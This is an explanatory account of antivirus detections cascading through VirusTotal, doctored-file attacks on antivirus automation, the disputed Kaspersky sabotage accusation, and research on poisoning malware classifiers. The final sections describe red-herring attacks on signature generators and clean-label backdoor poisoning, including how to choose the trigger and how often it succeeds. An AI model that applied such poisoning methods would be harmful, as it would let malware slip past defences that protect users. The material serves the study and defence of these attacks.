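By October 2009, a German computer magazine had shown that one company's false verdict could spread to many other scanners. It created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file.

Kaspersky repeated the experiment on a larger scale and presented it to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. Kalkuhl described both tests in *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky's research site, Securelist. Kaspersky created 20 harmless files, added fake detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 again over the next few days. After ten days, other companies were flagging all ten of those files, with up to 14 flagging the same one.

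Later accounts mix up the two tests. A 2015 Reuters article, quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2015), reported that the magazine created ten files. It also accused Kaspersky of sabotaging its rivals, which the company denies. Kaspersky's reply, in Quartz's *The Russian internet security firm Kaspersky is accused of sabotaging its rivals*, again gave the number as 20. The best evidence is Kalkuhl's post, written within weeks of the event, which reports that the magazine made one file and Kaspersky made 20.

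The test was less rigorous than it could have been because Kalkuhl gave no figures for the ten files without a fake detection, which should have shown how many alarms would have occurred without copying. Kalkuhl acknowledged that some of the detections probably came from aggressive heuristics, which are rules that flag a file for suspicious features rather than for matching known malware.

ESET, a rival whose product had flagged none of the files, raised further doubts on its blog, WeLiveSecurity (2010). Several companies had flagged only one or two files. Another had flagged them all, but only as "suspicious" and only in its online scanner. A company might also have adopted a verdict temporarily and dropped it once an analyst looked at the file. ESET did not dispute that companies copied, but objected that "up to 14" made varied reactions sound uniform.

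ESET also discussed a possible side effect reported by the journalist Larry Seltzer. After the test, at least two products flagged a trivial "hello world" program made with the same compiler (the tool that turns source code into a program) and settings as Kaspersky's files. ESET asked whether somebody had built a general rule from the fake detections. If so, false labels on a few files had changed verdicts on programs that nobody had uploaded, as happens when a classifier is poisoned. But the two products may already have distrusted that compiler.

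Kalkuhl and ESET's David Harley settled their differences in a joint post, *Cascading false positives*. They agreed that VirusTotal was not at fault, because Hispasec, the Spanish company that then ran it, had never endorsed using its scans as a substitute for checking a file. Panda Security, another antivirus company, wrote that no company in the industry was immune to the problem, including Kaspersky. Its example was a harmless program it had published in March 2010 so that customers could test their connection to its servers.

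### Dr.Web's test

Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main competitor in Russia, ran a similar test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, described it to KrebsOnSecurity in 2015 and said it had taken place more than three years earlier. Dr.Web slightly modified two clean files and sent them to a testing laboratory with a note saying they were harmless. The laboratory replied that seven antivirus products flagged them as malicious. A week later, half of the products did, although Dr.Web itself never flagged them.

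In Sharov's account, the first seven verdicts look like ordinary mistakes, perhaps by heuristics that reacted to the modifications. The evidence of copying is the increase over the following week. It is weaker than Kaspersky's evidence because Sharov named neither the laboratory nor the products, and a company could have reached the same wrong verdict by itself a few days late. Sharov also had an interest in the conclusion, since Dr.Web competed with the companies it accused of copying others. But the test had one advantage over Kaspersky's, because nobody had to invent a detection to start the spread, so an outsider with no antivirus company could have done the same.

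### A cascade with invented thresholds

In a simple model, one company's mistake can spread even to companies that would never copy a single competitor. Suppose one of 20 engines flags a harmless file. Four others copy all of its detections, six flag any file with at least three detections, and the remaining nine flag any file with at least ten. If every company responds to the count from the previous round, the number of engines flagging the file rises from 1 to 5, then to 11, and then to all 20.

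| Round of copying | Engines that start flagging the file | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One, by mistake | 1 |
| 1 | Four that copy it | 5 |
| 2 | Six that require three detections | 11 |
| 3 | Nine that require ten detections | 20 |

By the third round, the report shows 20/20, although only one company has examined the file and its verdict was wrong. The nine cautious companies each think that ten others have confirmed the verdict.

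Small changes can stop the spread. If the six cautious companies waited for six detections instead of three, the count would stop at five. If only one of the four copiers adopted the verdict, it would stop at two. The cautious companies' threshold protects them only if it is higher than the number of detections the other companies can produce.

Suppose the first company then discovers its mistake and withdraws the detection, and its four copiers do the same. The other 15 still flag the file. Each of them can see 14 other engines flagging it, which is more than either threshold requires, so none of them withdraws its detection. If the first company later checks VirusTotal, it will find 15 detections suggesting that its original verdict was right.

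Copying also invalidates the statistical argument for counting detections. If each of the 20 engines wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless files, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least ten would flag a given harmless file would be about one in 90 million. But under the copying rules above, any mistake by the first engine leads to 20 detections, so the chance is at least 5 percent.

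### How often engines follow one another

Zhu and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of real engines. They took 14,423 Windows programs that people had first uploaded on August 31, 2018, and had VirusTotal rescan them daily for 396 days, except for 18 days lost to technical problems. They then compared how 65 engines' verdicts changed over time.

Sixteen of the engines fell into five groups with almost identical histories. Three groups were pairs with an obvious explanation, such as Avast and AVG, which had merged, or Kaspersky and ZoneAlarm, which used Kaspersky's engine. Another group contained six engines, including Bitdefender, Emsisoft, GData and ESET, and any two of them had nearly identical histories on about 98 percent of the files. The last group contained Microsoft, Cyren and two McAfee engines.

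Much of this spread comes from licensing, which is legitimate. According to *MalDICT* (2023), 11 products in one collection of scans used Bitdefender's engine to some degree, often alongside their own technology. A mistake in a licensed engine can appear in several products at once without any company copying another's verdict. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that identifies which family a piece of malware belongs to, therefore counts related products that give the same answer as a single vote.

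To look for copying between companies, Zhu and colleagues counted how often engine *j* changed its verdict on a file within seven days after engine *i* had made the same change. They defined the influence of *i* on *j* as

*p*(*i*, *j*) = (*j*'s changes that followed *i*'s) / (all of *i*'s changes)

AegisLab, Arcabit, Comodo and F-Secure appeared to follow nearly all the others, and no engine led all the rest. But this score divides by the number of changes the leader made and ignores how many the follower made, so an engine that changes its verdicts constantly will often seem to follow another because it happened to change soon afterward. AegisLab made the most changes, 14 percent of the total, and F-Secure came second, so some of their apparent copying is probably coincidence.

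Zhu and colleagues also looked for engines that switched to a verdict another engine had held for at least a week. This happened less often, and the effect was stronger for switches to "malicious" than for switches to "harmless". If that reflects copying, alarms spread more easily than corrections, as in the invented example.

In *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*, Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2022) used 25 million VirusTotal reports from 2006 to 2016 to measure how often each pair of 93 antivirus engines agreed on whether a file was malicious. They estimated that about 60 percent of this agreement came from direct links such as copying, shared ownership and licensing, and they could not account for the rest.

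Even the 60 percent may include agreement that has nothing to do with links between companies, because engines can also agree when each correctly detects the same malware on its own. The method looks for agreement between two engines that equals the product of one number for each engine. Two independent engines that each detect 90 percent of malware will both detect about 81 percent of it, which is also such a product (0.9 × 0.9).

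Engines can also agree because they share a weakness. Zhu and colleagues made 80 harmless programs and disguised their code with obfuscation tools, which honest developers use to protect their work from copying and criminals use to hide malware. About three-quarters of the engines flagged at least some of them, and about a quarter flagged more than 70 percent. The rates were similar on the first and last days of a three-month trial, so most of these false alarms did not need time to spread. The engines flagged almost none of 156 ordinary programs without the disguise.

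Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*. They compressed and encrypted WinRAR, a popular program for making archives, and between 31 and 40 of 72 engines on VirusTotal flagged the result. A threshold of three or even ten detections would not prevent mistakes of this kind. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, keeping false alarms on disguised programs below about 5 percent of all flagged files required a threshold of 45 to 55 engines, which caught only about half of the malware.

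### Following the files

Galloway and colleagues also followed files from company to company. They built harmless programs that imitated keyloggers, which record what a person types, and sent a different one to each of 30 security companies and services. Each time one of these programs ran, it contacted a web address unique to that run and saved a new copy of itself with a record of its earlier runs. If another company later ran the copy, the researchers could see its route.

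Twenty of the 30 programs were run, usually within half an hour of the upload. Only about one in six of the recipients passed anything on, and four of them acted as hubs that collected and redistributed material for the rest. Delays mattered at the hubs. One antivirus company seemed to wait about two days before sending the program it had received to a hub, and a burst of activity by other companies followed.

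Services that block dangerous websites also listed some of the addresses that the programs contacted, often within a day. The domain registrar suspended several of the domains after 8 to 11 days, in one case citing a blocklist as the reason. The original verdicts were understandable because the programs were designed to look suspicious. But the programs and that domain were harmless, and the domain went offline because the registrar relied on another organisation's list.

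### Verdicts that flip

Copying another company's verdict is also risky because the verdict may soon change. Zhu and colleagues counted about 2.6 million verdict changes in a year of daily scans. More than two-thirds came from short-lived glitches, in which an engine switched its verdict and switched it back the next day. A company that copied a verdict during a glitch could keep a detection that the original engine had already dropped.

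Most verdict changes coincided with an update to the engine. But in 15 percent of cases the engine's verdict changed while its version number and date of last update stayed the same, and the researchers could not explain why. Another 3 percent probably came from VirusTotal running several copies of an engine, not all of which had received the latest update.

Counting detections removes most of this variation. With a threshold of one, 42 percent of the files would have counted as malicious on some days and harmless on others, but only 3 percent would have with a threshold of two. This helps explain why counting is popular, but a stable label can still be wrong, as in the invented cascade, where the 20 engines would return the same wrong verdict every day.

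Joyce and colleagues found that relations between engines also change over the years. Agreement shifted abruptly across many engines in April and May 2011, and again for at least seven months from July 2014, for reasons they could not identify. They recommended rechecking any training labels from those periods. They also suggested that anyone combining verdicts should change each engine's weight over time, since a fixed list of trusted engines would go out of date.

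### The case for sharing

Despite these problems, no company could do the work alone. IMDEA Software (2023), a research institute in Madrid, reported on a study of 328 million VirusTotal reports on 235 million files from one year. Spending an hour on each file would take more than 117,000 full-time analysts a year. Most of the files are slight variations on known programs and don't need that much attention, but somebody has to identify the ones that do.

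Sharing also helps companies detect files they initially missed. Zhu and colleagues disguised known ransomware to make 60 samples that were new to VirusTotal. The engines detected more of them after 15 weeks than on the first day, and by then about three-quarters of the engines caught nearly all of them. Some of the improvement may have come from each company's own work, but every company had received the samples at the start.

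Readers of the KrebsOnSecurity article disagreed about whether the experiments had exposed anything shameful. Kurt Wismer thought that files already classified by experts at another company were the least likely to be misclassified, and that companies would duplicate work instead of dividing it if each rechecked every file. Another reader replied that customers pay for a product assuming its maker has checked what it blocks, and that a wrong detection could disrupt a company network full of unusual but legitimate software.

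Both arguments depend on how a company uses the shared verdict. Wismer's division of labour works only if somebody has analysed the file and the companies make different mistakes. A count on VirusTotal doesn't show who has analysed the file, and products that license the same engine make the same mistakes. ESET's remedy was for companies to confirm that a file is malicious before adding a detection for it.

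Doing this by hand for every file would bring back the work that sharing is supposed to save, so companies automate part of it by testing new detections against collections of known clean programs. VirusTotal started a shared collection in 2015 (Grooten, 2015, *VirusTotal project aims to remediate false positives*). Sharov called such checks essential, but admitted that Dr.Web still had false positives because it could never collect every clean file in the world.

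## Doctored files and the accusation against Kaspersky

The wrong verdicts on the 20 files that Kaspersky made for its 2010 test of copying did no harm because nobody depended on those files. A doctored file is more dangerous because it is a copy of a program people use, such as a printer installer, altered to look malicious. An antivirus company that builds a careless detection from the copy will also block the original on its customers' computers.

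AVG, Kaspersky and Microsoft have reported receiving doctored files between 2009 and 2013, and Avast found some too. In August 2015, two former Kaspersky employees told Reuters that the company had been making such files to sabotage its rivals. Kaspersky denies it, and nobody has published proof of who sent any of the files.

### How a doctored file works

The attacker takes a common program and inserts something scanners associate with malware, either working malicious code or a fragment that matches some company's signatures. The attacker then uploads the altered copy to VirusTotal, where some engines flag it, and other companies receive the file along with those verdicts. Many companies' systems automatically add a detection once a file looks suspicious enough, without an analyst opening it.

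This is clean-label poisoning, so the attacker never has to give a false verdict, unlike Kaspersky in its 2010 test. The label may even be correct, because the altered copy may contain malicious code. The damage occurs later, when a system selects the features it will use to recognise the file.

An exact-match detection identifies a file by its hash. The altered copy and the original have different hashes, so the detection blocks the copy and leaves the original alone. But exact matching also misses every variant of a real malicious program. Companies therefore also use near matches, which cover any file that shares certain features with the sample, such as a stretch of code. The number of new malicious files each day was pushing companies to make detections as generic as possible, according to WeLiveSecurity's *False positives and apportioning blame* (2010). VirusTotal (2015) wrote that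 generic signatures very often led to mistaken detections.

An invented example shows how easily a near match can hit the original. Suppose a program consists of 1,000 blocks of code and the attacker adds ten. An automatic system picks three blocks at random from the altered copy and flags every file that contains all three. The chance that all three came from the original program is

(1,000 × 999 × 998) / (1,010 × 1,009 × 1,008)

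or about 97 percent. Real systems choose more carefully, and the usual test against known clean files can catch the mistake, but only if the collection includes the program.

Chung and Mok had already described a similar attack on network defences in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (2006). Some of these defences write their own signatures to block new worms, and an attacker could trick them into blocking legitimate traffic. Checking each signature against a collection of normal traffic helps prevent this, but Chung and Mok later devised two attacks that get past the check when the traffic has certain features common in practice.

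### Microsoft's false alarms of March 2013

On March 7, 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began flagging three harmless programs. It identified a Brother printer installer as a Trojan, an Epson service as FakeRean (a family of programs that pose as security software), and a utility called File Scout as another Trojan. The mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers and took Microsoft up to eight hours to correct, according to *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013), the abstract of a talk by two Microsoft researchers. Dennis Batchelder led the company's antimalware research.

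A day earlier, hundreds of doctored files had reached Microsoft's automatic systems. According to the slides for the talk, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), somebody had put fragments of antivirus companies' signatures into the "resource" section of clean programs, where Windows programs normally keep things like icons and text. The files went to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Microsoft's automation mistook one of them for known malware in disguise and wrote a proactive signature, meant to catch future variants as well. It based this signature on the clean code, so the signature also matched the genuine program.

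Batchelder later told Reuters that someone had jammed "a wad of bad code" into a legitimate file, but the abstract and slides mention only fragments of signatures, which don't have to do anything when the program runs. If the abstract and slides are right, the sender didn't need malware, only a good knowledge of what the scanners were matching.

The wave of doctored programs lasted until April 12 and consisted of about 300 files, none of which Microsoft had seen on a customer's computer. From April 29, Microsoft received about 2,000 junk files built to attack what it called static signatures, and they were still arriving at the time of the talk in October.

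A static signature identified part of a file by a CRC, a short checksum designed to catch accidental copying errors. An attacker can easily construct different data with the same CRC. If a company adds a static signature for a junk file built to share its checksum with a clean program, the signature will block the clean program too. One junk file matched VisualBoyAdvance, a program for playing Game Boy games on a computer, and another matched a real Trojan. Batchelder and Jia called the outcome "almost" a false positive. Microsoft then required a match on SHA-1, a much longer code that is far harder to forge.

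Batchelder and Jia thought the sender was looking for weaknesses, first in Microsoft's automation and then in its signatures. They presented a deliberate attack on one chosen program as a future danger. They searched the previous three months for signs that somebody had already used Microsoft's software this way and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. If they were right, the printer owners may have been harmed by an experiment rather than a planned attack on Brother or Epson.

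The number of files is uncertain. Reuters reported that Batchelder's team eventually found thousands of good files altered to look bad, but most of the files counted in the slides were junk. According to a press report of a talk by Batchelder, reposted as cyberinfocts' *Weaponized antivirus* (2013), about 10,000 "poisoned" files a month reached Microsoft through sample sharing. This figure may include files that several companies had passed on, or files from several senders.

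The attacks continued in December 2013, when another doctored file caused false alarms, according to a Microsoft post reprinted by Secure Hunter as *Protection metrics* (2014). The file raised Microsoft's measure of the impact of incorrect detections from about one in a million in a normal month to one in 100,000. Several other antivirus companies appeared to be targets.

### What AVG, Avast and Kaspersky reported

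AVG received bad samples in waves, usually four a year for about four years, its former chief technology officer, Yuval Ben-Itzhak, told Reuters. He said the last wave came at the beginning of 2013, and that the waves stopped after AVG set up filters for such files and improved its detection engine. If the sender gave up because the files no longer worked, they must have been checking the results, which anyone could do on VirusTotal. Microsoft's trouble began at about the time AVG's ended. The same sender may have moved from AVG to Microsoft, but nothing published connects the two.

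Avast found doctored versions of network drivers, the programs that let a computer communicate over a network, in many languages. Its chief operating officer, Ondrej Vlcek, suspected well-equipped malware writers who "wanted to have some fun" at the industry's expense. The range of languages suggests that the sender wanted to reach users in many countries, although a simple script could have produced all the versions.

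Reuters doesn't name a specific Avast failure that these drivers caused. On December 5, 2012, an Avast update deleted tcpip.sys, a file that Windows XP needs for its network connection, so affected users had to look up the repair instructions on another computer, according to *Avast! Antivirus Removes Critical File on Windows XP* (2012). There is no evidence that a doctored driver caused this, though one could have. Kaspersky's own product flagged tcpip.sys in October 2013, according to VandenBrink's *Kaspersky flags TCPIP.SYS as Malware*, and no known evidence ties that mistake to a doctored file either.

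Antivirus companies also flagged harmless files through their own mistakes. In December 2009 an Avast update flagged hundreds of innocent files, including drivers and software from Adobe, as worms. Virus Bulletin's *False positive problem hits avast! users* (2009) attributed this to human error. The former Kaspersky employees later named 2009 to 2013 as the peak of the sabotage, so at least one false alarm from those years had a cause other than doctored files.

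Eugene Kaspersky (2015), the company's co-founder, describes its own case in more detail in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, a post on his personal blog. In November 2012 Kaspersky's products flagged the programs people use to run Steam, the Mail.ru game centre and QQ, a chat service owned by the Chinese company Tencent. He says the company's laboratory had been receiving slightly modified copies of these programs for several months, several dozen in total, through VirusTotal and similar channels. The sender had put malicious code exactly where automatic systems would search for it, so the company suspected that the sender already knew how different companies' detection worked.

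The false alarms began only when the owners of the three programs released updates. Eugene Kaspersky explains that the system compared the new versions with its malware database, found very similar files there, and judged the new versions malicious. He doesn't explain why the older versions weren't flagged. A list of known clean files would account for it, because a scanner can use such a list to recognise an old version by its hash, but not a newly released update. The detection could then go unnoticed for months, until a software company released a new version.

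Customers would have seen the false alarms. The claim that doctored files caused them depends on the company's word, and the company declined to give Reuters copies of the samples.

### The meeting in Berlin

Batchelder and Jia spoke at the Virus Bulletin conference, an annual meeting of malware researchers, in Berlin, held from October 2 to 4, 2013. They urged companies to work together "before we have a catastrophe". In one example, two of the doctored files had turned up in the August test collection of AV-Test, a German laboratory that rates antivirus products. Antivirus companies had passed the files to services that collect samples, and those services had passed them to the testers, who trusted the source. This gave companies an incentive to add useless detections to raise their test scores, a problem Kalkuhl had complained about in 2010.

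Representatives of the leading antivirus companies then met privately. No minutes seem to have been published, and the known accounts are recollections that appeared in August 2015, after Reuters printed the accusation. Kaspersky Lab (2015) says in its official statement that the companies exchanged information about the incidents, discussed possible motives and tried to agree on a plan.

Recollections differ on whom the participants suspected. According to The Register's *I've seen Kaspersky slap his staff with a walrus penis* (2015), some of those present recalled a prevailing view that malware writers were probably responsible. Eugene Kaspersky remembered one theory that a powerful malicious group was adjusting its malware to avoid detection, and another that an antivirus company was behind the attack. His recollection of the second theory is more believable because mentioning it did not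 help him just after Reuters had named his own company.

If the companies suspected one of their own, they had no evidence to take it further. Batchelder had told his staff not to try to identify the sender, because every company's systems relied on trust and he cared more about fixing that. This may have been sensible engineering, but it meant that one of the companies with the best data did not look for the culprit.

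### The former employees' account

On August 14, 2015, Reuters published the accusation in an article by Joseph Menn. The two former employees said that Kaspersky had manipulated rivals into false positives off and on for more than ten years. They said Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks himself, partly to punish smaller companies that he thought were copying his software instead of developing their own. Another motive, they said, was to gain market share.

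The two sources said that Kaspersky researchers spent weeks or months at a time on these projects, mainly taking apart rivals' scanners to find out how to make them flag good files. The researchers would then inject bad code into a common program and send it anonymously to VirusTotal. The sources named Microsoft, AVG and Avast as targets, and said that Kaspersky chose Microsoft partly because many smaller companies followed its verdicts. They described the sabotage as an escalation of the company's open protest in 2010, when it publicised its test of copying and saw little change.

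Parts of the accusation are plausible. Kaspersky had complained publicly about copying, and it certainly had people who could reverse-engineer a rival's scanner. The two sources said they belonged to a small group who knew about the operation, so other employees' silence about it proves little.

Reuters's sources declined to describe any particular attack in detail, and Reuters stated that it had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case. Batchelder and Jia had publicly presented the technique almost two years earlier, so the sources could have described it without inside knowledge. The dates are also weak evidence. The sources said the alleged attacks peaked between 2009 and 2013, which agrees with AVG's four years of bad samples. But Ben-Itzhak had told Reuters about those samples in April, four months before the article, and Reuters doesn't say whether the sources gave their dates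 independently.

Three days after the article, bit-tech's *Eugene Kaspersky denies sabotaging rivals' software* (2015) noted that Reuters had added no further evidence. Reuters added more at the end of the month.

### The emails about AVG

The second article, on August 28, 2015, quoted emails that Eugene Kaspersky had allegedly written to colleagues in 2009. Reuters reported that in one from July 23, he accused AVG of poaching his staff and wrote of a growing desire to "smack them with their falses". On October 7 he urged his team to consider "rubbing them out in the outhouse", a phrase borrowed from Vladimir Putin's threat against Chechen rebels, and added that the company's European chief was "very positive about falses". The next day he wrote that rubbing out was a method "which we will DEFINITELY use".

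In that last email, he also wrote that the company had already done this to a competitor in China in 2002 and 2003, and he credited this "rubber bomb" with some of the company's success there. The name comes from a Russian joke about an explosive that keeps bouncing. A former employee identified the competitor as Jiangmin, then one of China's biggest antivirus companies. A Chinese expert who had worked with both companies said Jiangmin had been copying Kaspersky's detections. After threats and licensing talks failed, the expert said, Kaspersky faked some detections to cause problems for Jiangmin's customers. Two former Jiangmin engineers confirmed the copying. Jiangmin's general manager declined to comment.

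If the emails are genuine, they are much stronger evidence than the first article, because they show the head of the company proposing to use false positives against a named rival and claiming that it had worked before. Reuters acknowledged that they don't confirm that anybody attacked AVG. They also don't describe a technique. In the Chinese case, the alleged trick was to publish false detections for a thief to copy, which requires no doctored files and doesn't involve VirusTotal. Proof of the "rubber bomb" would therefore not establish who sent the altered drivers and printer installers.

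In at least part of the correspondence, "falses" could refer to a harmless test. In October 2009 the German magazine had already run its test of copying, and Kaspersky had not yet run its own. Embarrassing AVG in public just before it sold its shares would also have been a form of revenge. A 2012 Russian forum post attributed to Eugene Kaspersky, quoted in a reader's comment on *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?* (Schneier, 2015), supports this reading. It describes the test with the magazine and a later presentation of the same matter to market analysts, on the grounds that investors ought to learn the truth about "scoundrels" such as AVG and Avast. The attribution is unverified, and the post is as hostile to AVG as the emails are. The innocent reading also doesn't fit the Chinese precedent, since a harmless test wouldn't have driven customers away from Jiangmin.

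Some of Schneier's readers saw nothing wrong with planting false detections for rivals to copy. One compared it to an experiment in which Google made up results for about 100 nonsense searches to catch Microsoft's search engine, Bing, using its data. The comparison fits the harmless files Kaspersky used in 2010, but not a false detection of a program people need, because that takes software away from a rival's customers, who copied nothing.

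### Denials, doubts and other suspects

Kaspersky Lab completely denied the sabotage, saying that it had never run a secret campaign of this kind, which it called "unethical, dishonest and illegal". It described the open test of 2010 as a one-time experiment. In a separate statement, Kaspersky Lab (2015) was more guarded about the emails, saying that they "may not be legitimate" and that Reuters had taken "supposed statements" out of context. It did not call them forgeries, although it was better placed than anyone to check whether its founder had written them.

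Several people with no obvious reason to protect Kaspersky doubted the story. Liam O'Murchu, a manager at its rival Symantec, wrote that Symantec had investigated the attacks and had not found out who was behind them, but that it had some suspects and Kaspersky was not among them. His is probably the most useful outside opinion because it came from an investigation, though he didn't say what it covered or who the suspects were.

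Boris Sharov of Dr.Web told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that he wasn't sure Kaspersky would have deliberately attacked another company. He argued that nobody can fool a company that analyses every file itself. But Microsoft had automatic analysis, lists of clean files and a validation process for new signatures, and the doctored files still fooled it. How careless the victims were also has no bearing on who sent the files. Sharov also questioned the timing of the accusation, as relations between Russia and the United States were getting worse.

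The Register raised a similar suspicion, because Kaspersky had exposed spying programs and linked them to Western governments, but admitted that there was no direct evidence of a smear campaign. Its better argument was that poisoning samples would be risky, since antivirus companies depend on one another's samples and a company caught doing it would lose that cooperation. Their researchers are also good at tracing such tampering, so the secret would probably have come out. The Register suspected that disgruntled former employees had misrepresented the open experiment of 2010. Its article appeared two weeks before the emails did. If the emails are real, they weaken the argument about risk, because they show that the chief executive was willing to consider poisoning samples.

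Malware writers are the leading alternative suspects. Batchelder had spoken of crime syndicates that wanted to make antivirus products attack their own users, and that might also benefit if companies became slower to share samples. Kaspersky's theory that a group was adjusting its malware fits the probing that Microsoft observed, because somebody who knows what triggers a detection can avoid it. A false alarm may also force a company to withdraw a signature that was catching real malware. However, a criminal who found a weakness in a scanner would normally use it quietly, since sending thousands of odd files to antivirus companies makes a fix more likely.

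More than one party may have sent the files. Gunter Ollmann, a former chief technology officer of the security firm IOActive, noted that security researchers and students also play around with submissions to antivirus engines. AVG's regular waves, Avast's drivers in many languages, the delayed false alarms at Kaspersky and Microsoft's junk files have little in common except the route they took. Kaspersky could have been responsible for some of them and a victim of others, a possibility that both the accusation and the denials leave out.

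### Whether anything has settled the question

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the sabotage claim since 2015, and no company has publicly identified the sender of the doctored files. The two anonymous sources do not appear to have followed up on the reports.

In June 2024 the US Commerce Department barred Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the country, as announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024). The stated concern was that the Russian government could use the company to gather sensitive data about Americans and their businesses, according to the passage quoted in JD Supra's *Commerce Department Bans Kaspersky*. The Treasury Department also sanctioned twelve of the company's executives and senior leaders. The ban was imposed for a different reason and is not evidence for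 or against the accusation that Kaspersky's founder ordered attacks on AVG in 2009.

The files are unlikely to show who was responsible. VirusTotal might once have had records of who uploaded them, but Microsoft found that the doctored files it received had come through Tor, so those records would not show the sender's address. The targeted scanners could not distinguish the sender from any other member of the public. Stronger proof would have to come from inside the responsible group, such as working files that match the samples Microsoft and AVG received, or a witness willing to describe one attack under their own name.

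## Mutated ransomware uploads and experiments on malware classifiers

The doctored files of 2009 to 2013 started as harmless programs, but in 2020 the antivirus company McAfee reported a flood of uploads made from real ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE, lists the case as "VirusTotal Poisoning". The VirusTotal example in the NIST taxonomy is presumably the same case, so two standard reference works may rely on one short report. There is little evidence that the uploads changed any classifier, and most of what is known about such attacks comes from experiments.

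### The "VirusTotal Poisoning" case

McAfee's researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family, a group of programs with a common origin. Somebody had sent many samples of it to a malware-sharing platform within a short time. The samples had equivalent text strings and the same compile time, which is when the program was built. Only their code differed, and it was 74 to 98 percent similar. The researchers concluded that somebody had run one sample through metame, a tool that rewrites a program's instructions, to produce "mutant" variants.

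That conclusion is convincing because separately built programs would normally have different compile times. A tool that swaps instructions can leave the compile time and the text unchanged, so copies of one original would match in the ways McAfee described. VirusTotal would still have treated each copy as a new file.

Many of the mutants didn't run. MITRE writes in its summary that they "would not always be executable", but in its list of steps that most of them won't run. Several antivirus companies still labeled them as members of the family, either after their own analysis or by copying one another's verdicts. The label is defensible because a broken copy still contains the family's code, even though it can't lock anybody's files.

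The claim about poisoning is weaker, and its wording changed early on. An early draft in MITRE's public code repository credited the report to Christiaan Beek of McAfee's threat research team and gave the source as "None". In that draft, the last step was poisoning the models that identify the ransomware family. In the version committed on December 3 by the GitHub user keithmanville (2020, *added VirusTotal case-study*), the mutants had instead poisoned "the dataset" that the models use, and the line about the source was gone. MITRE's 2026 edition keeps the newer wording, lists no references and gives the attacker as unknown. It credits McAfee's team but no longer names Beek.

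The change from "models" to "dataset" matters because unwanted files can be in a training set without changing any of a model's decisions. MITRE doesn't name an affected company or model, and gives no accuracy figures for before or after the uploads. It classifies the step under a technique that, according to MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data*, plants a weakness that a later item can activate. Nobody has reported such an item in this case. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats the account and files it under "Ingest Poisoning", but adds no new evidence.

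In principle, the mutants could have damaged a classifier or improved it. If metame leaves typical sequences of filler instructions in the programs it rewrites, a classifier trained on many mutants might treat those sequences as signs of ransomware and flag harmless programs that contain them. But a classifier trained on many rewritten copies of one ransomware program might also learn to ignore the rewriting. Developers of image classifiers rotate and crop their training pictures for a similar reason, so that the classifier learns to ignore such changes.

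The sender's purpose is just as uncertain. A ransomware author may have been testing which variants escaped detection, in order to evade it later. A student may have been trying out metame. Or someone may have been probing companies' automation, as Batchelder and Jia suspected in Microsoft's case in 2013. A careful poisoner would probably have varied the compile times, since identical ones make the files easy to group, but attackers can be careless.

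### Misleading signature generators

In 2006, researchers showed that misleading samples could corrupt an automatic defence. They targeted systems such as Polygraph, which looked for common features in the network traffic of polymorphic worms (self-spreading programs that change their appearance with each copy) and used these to generate signatures. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) summarise two attacks in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*. Roberto Perdisci and colleagues added crafted noise to the traffic, so that the system could not produce a useful signature. James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song proposed "red herring" attacks, in which the worm carries irrelevant features until the system relies on them, and then drops them.

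Suppose a system flags traffic only if it contains every feature shared by all the worm samples collected so far. A worm needs three features to work, and its author adds ten that do nothing, so the signature has 13 conditions. The author then releases copies without one of the ten, and they go undetected. Once the system has collected some of those copies, it shortens the signature to 12 conditions, and the author drops another feature. The worm can evade detection ten times this way, even though every sample the system learned from was a correctly labeled worm.

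Severi and colleagues credit this work with first suggesting that an attacker doesn't need to control the labels. Both attacks were meant to cause false negatives, whereas Chung and Mok's allergy attack of the same year was meant to cause false positives. Later researchers proved lower bounds on how many mistakes such signature generators must make. Others poisoned Malheur, a tool that groups malware by its behaviour. The Malheur attack is closer to the ATLAS case, where the uploads also affected how companies grouped malware into families.

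### Backdoors with correct labels

Severi and colleagues tested a similar idea on machine-learning classifiers. In their scenario, the attacker uploads harmless programs that all carry a chosen mark, a combination of values for a few measurable properties. Antivirus engines correctly report these programs as harmless. A security company gets the labeled files from a sharing service and trains its classifier on them. The classifier learns to treat the mark as a sign of a harmless file, and the attacker then adds the mark to malware.

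This is a backdoor, with the mark as its trigger. If *F* is the classifier trained on clean data, *B* the poisoned one, and 0 the output for "harmless", the attacker wants

*B*(ordinary file) = *F*(ordinary file)

*B*(malware with the mark) = 0

The main experiments used EMBER, a public collection that describes each Windows program by 2,351 numbers. The training set contained 600,000 programs, half of them malicious. Severi and colleagues attacked two classifiers, a set of decision trees and a neural network, both about 99 percent accurate before the attack.

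To choose the mark, they used SHAP, a method that divides a classifier's output for one file among the file's features:

output = *φ*₀ + *φ*₁ + *φ*₂ + … + *φ*ₘ

Each *φ* after the first is the contribution of one feature, positive if the feature pushes the verdict towards "malicious" and negative if it pushes it towards "harmless". Features with large contributions give the attacker the most influence. Severi and colleagues tried setting features to rare values, which the classifier has little other evidence about, and to combinations of values that already occur together in real harmless programs.

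In the test most favourable to the attacker, 6,000 marked files made up 1 percent of the training set and the mark used eight features. The decision-tree classifier passed as harmless more than 97 percent of the marked malware that it had previously caught, and its accuracy on ordinary files fell by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. With 1,500 marked files, or 0.25 percent, it still passed more than half. The neural network resisted small marks better, but it passed about 95 percent when the mark used 32 features.

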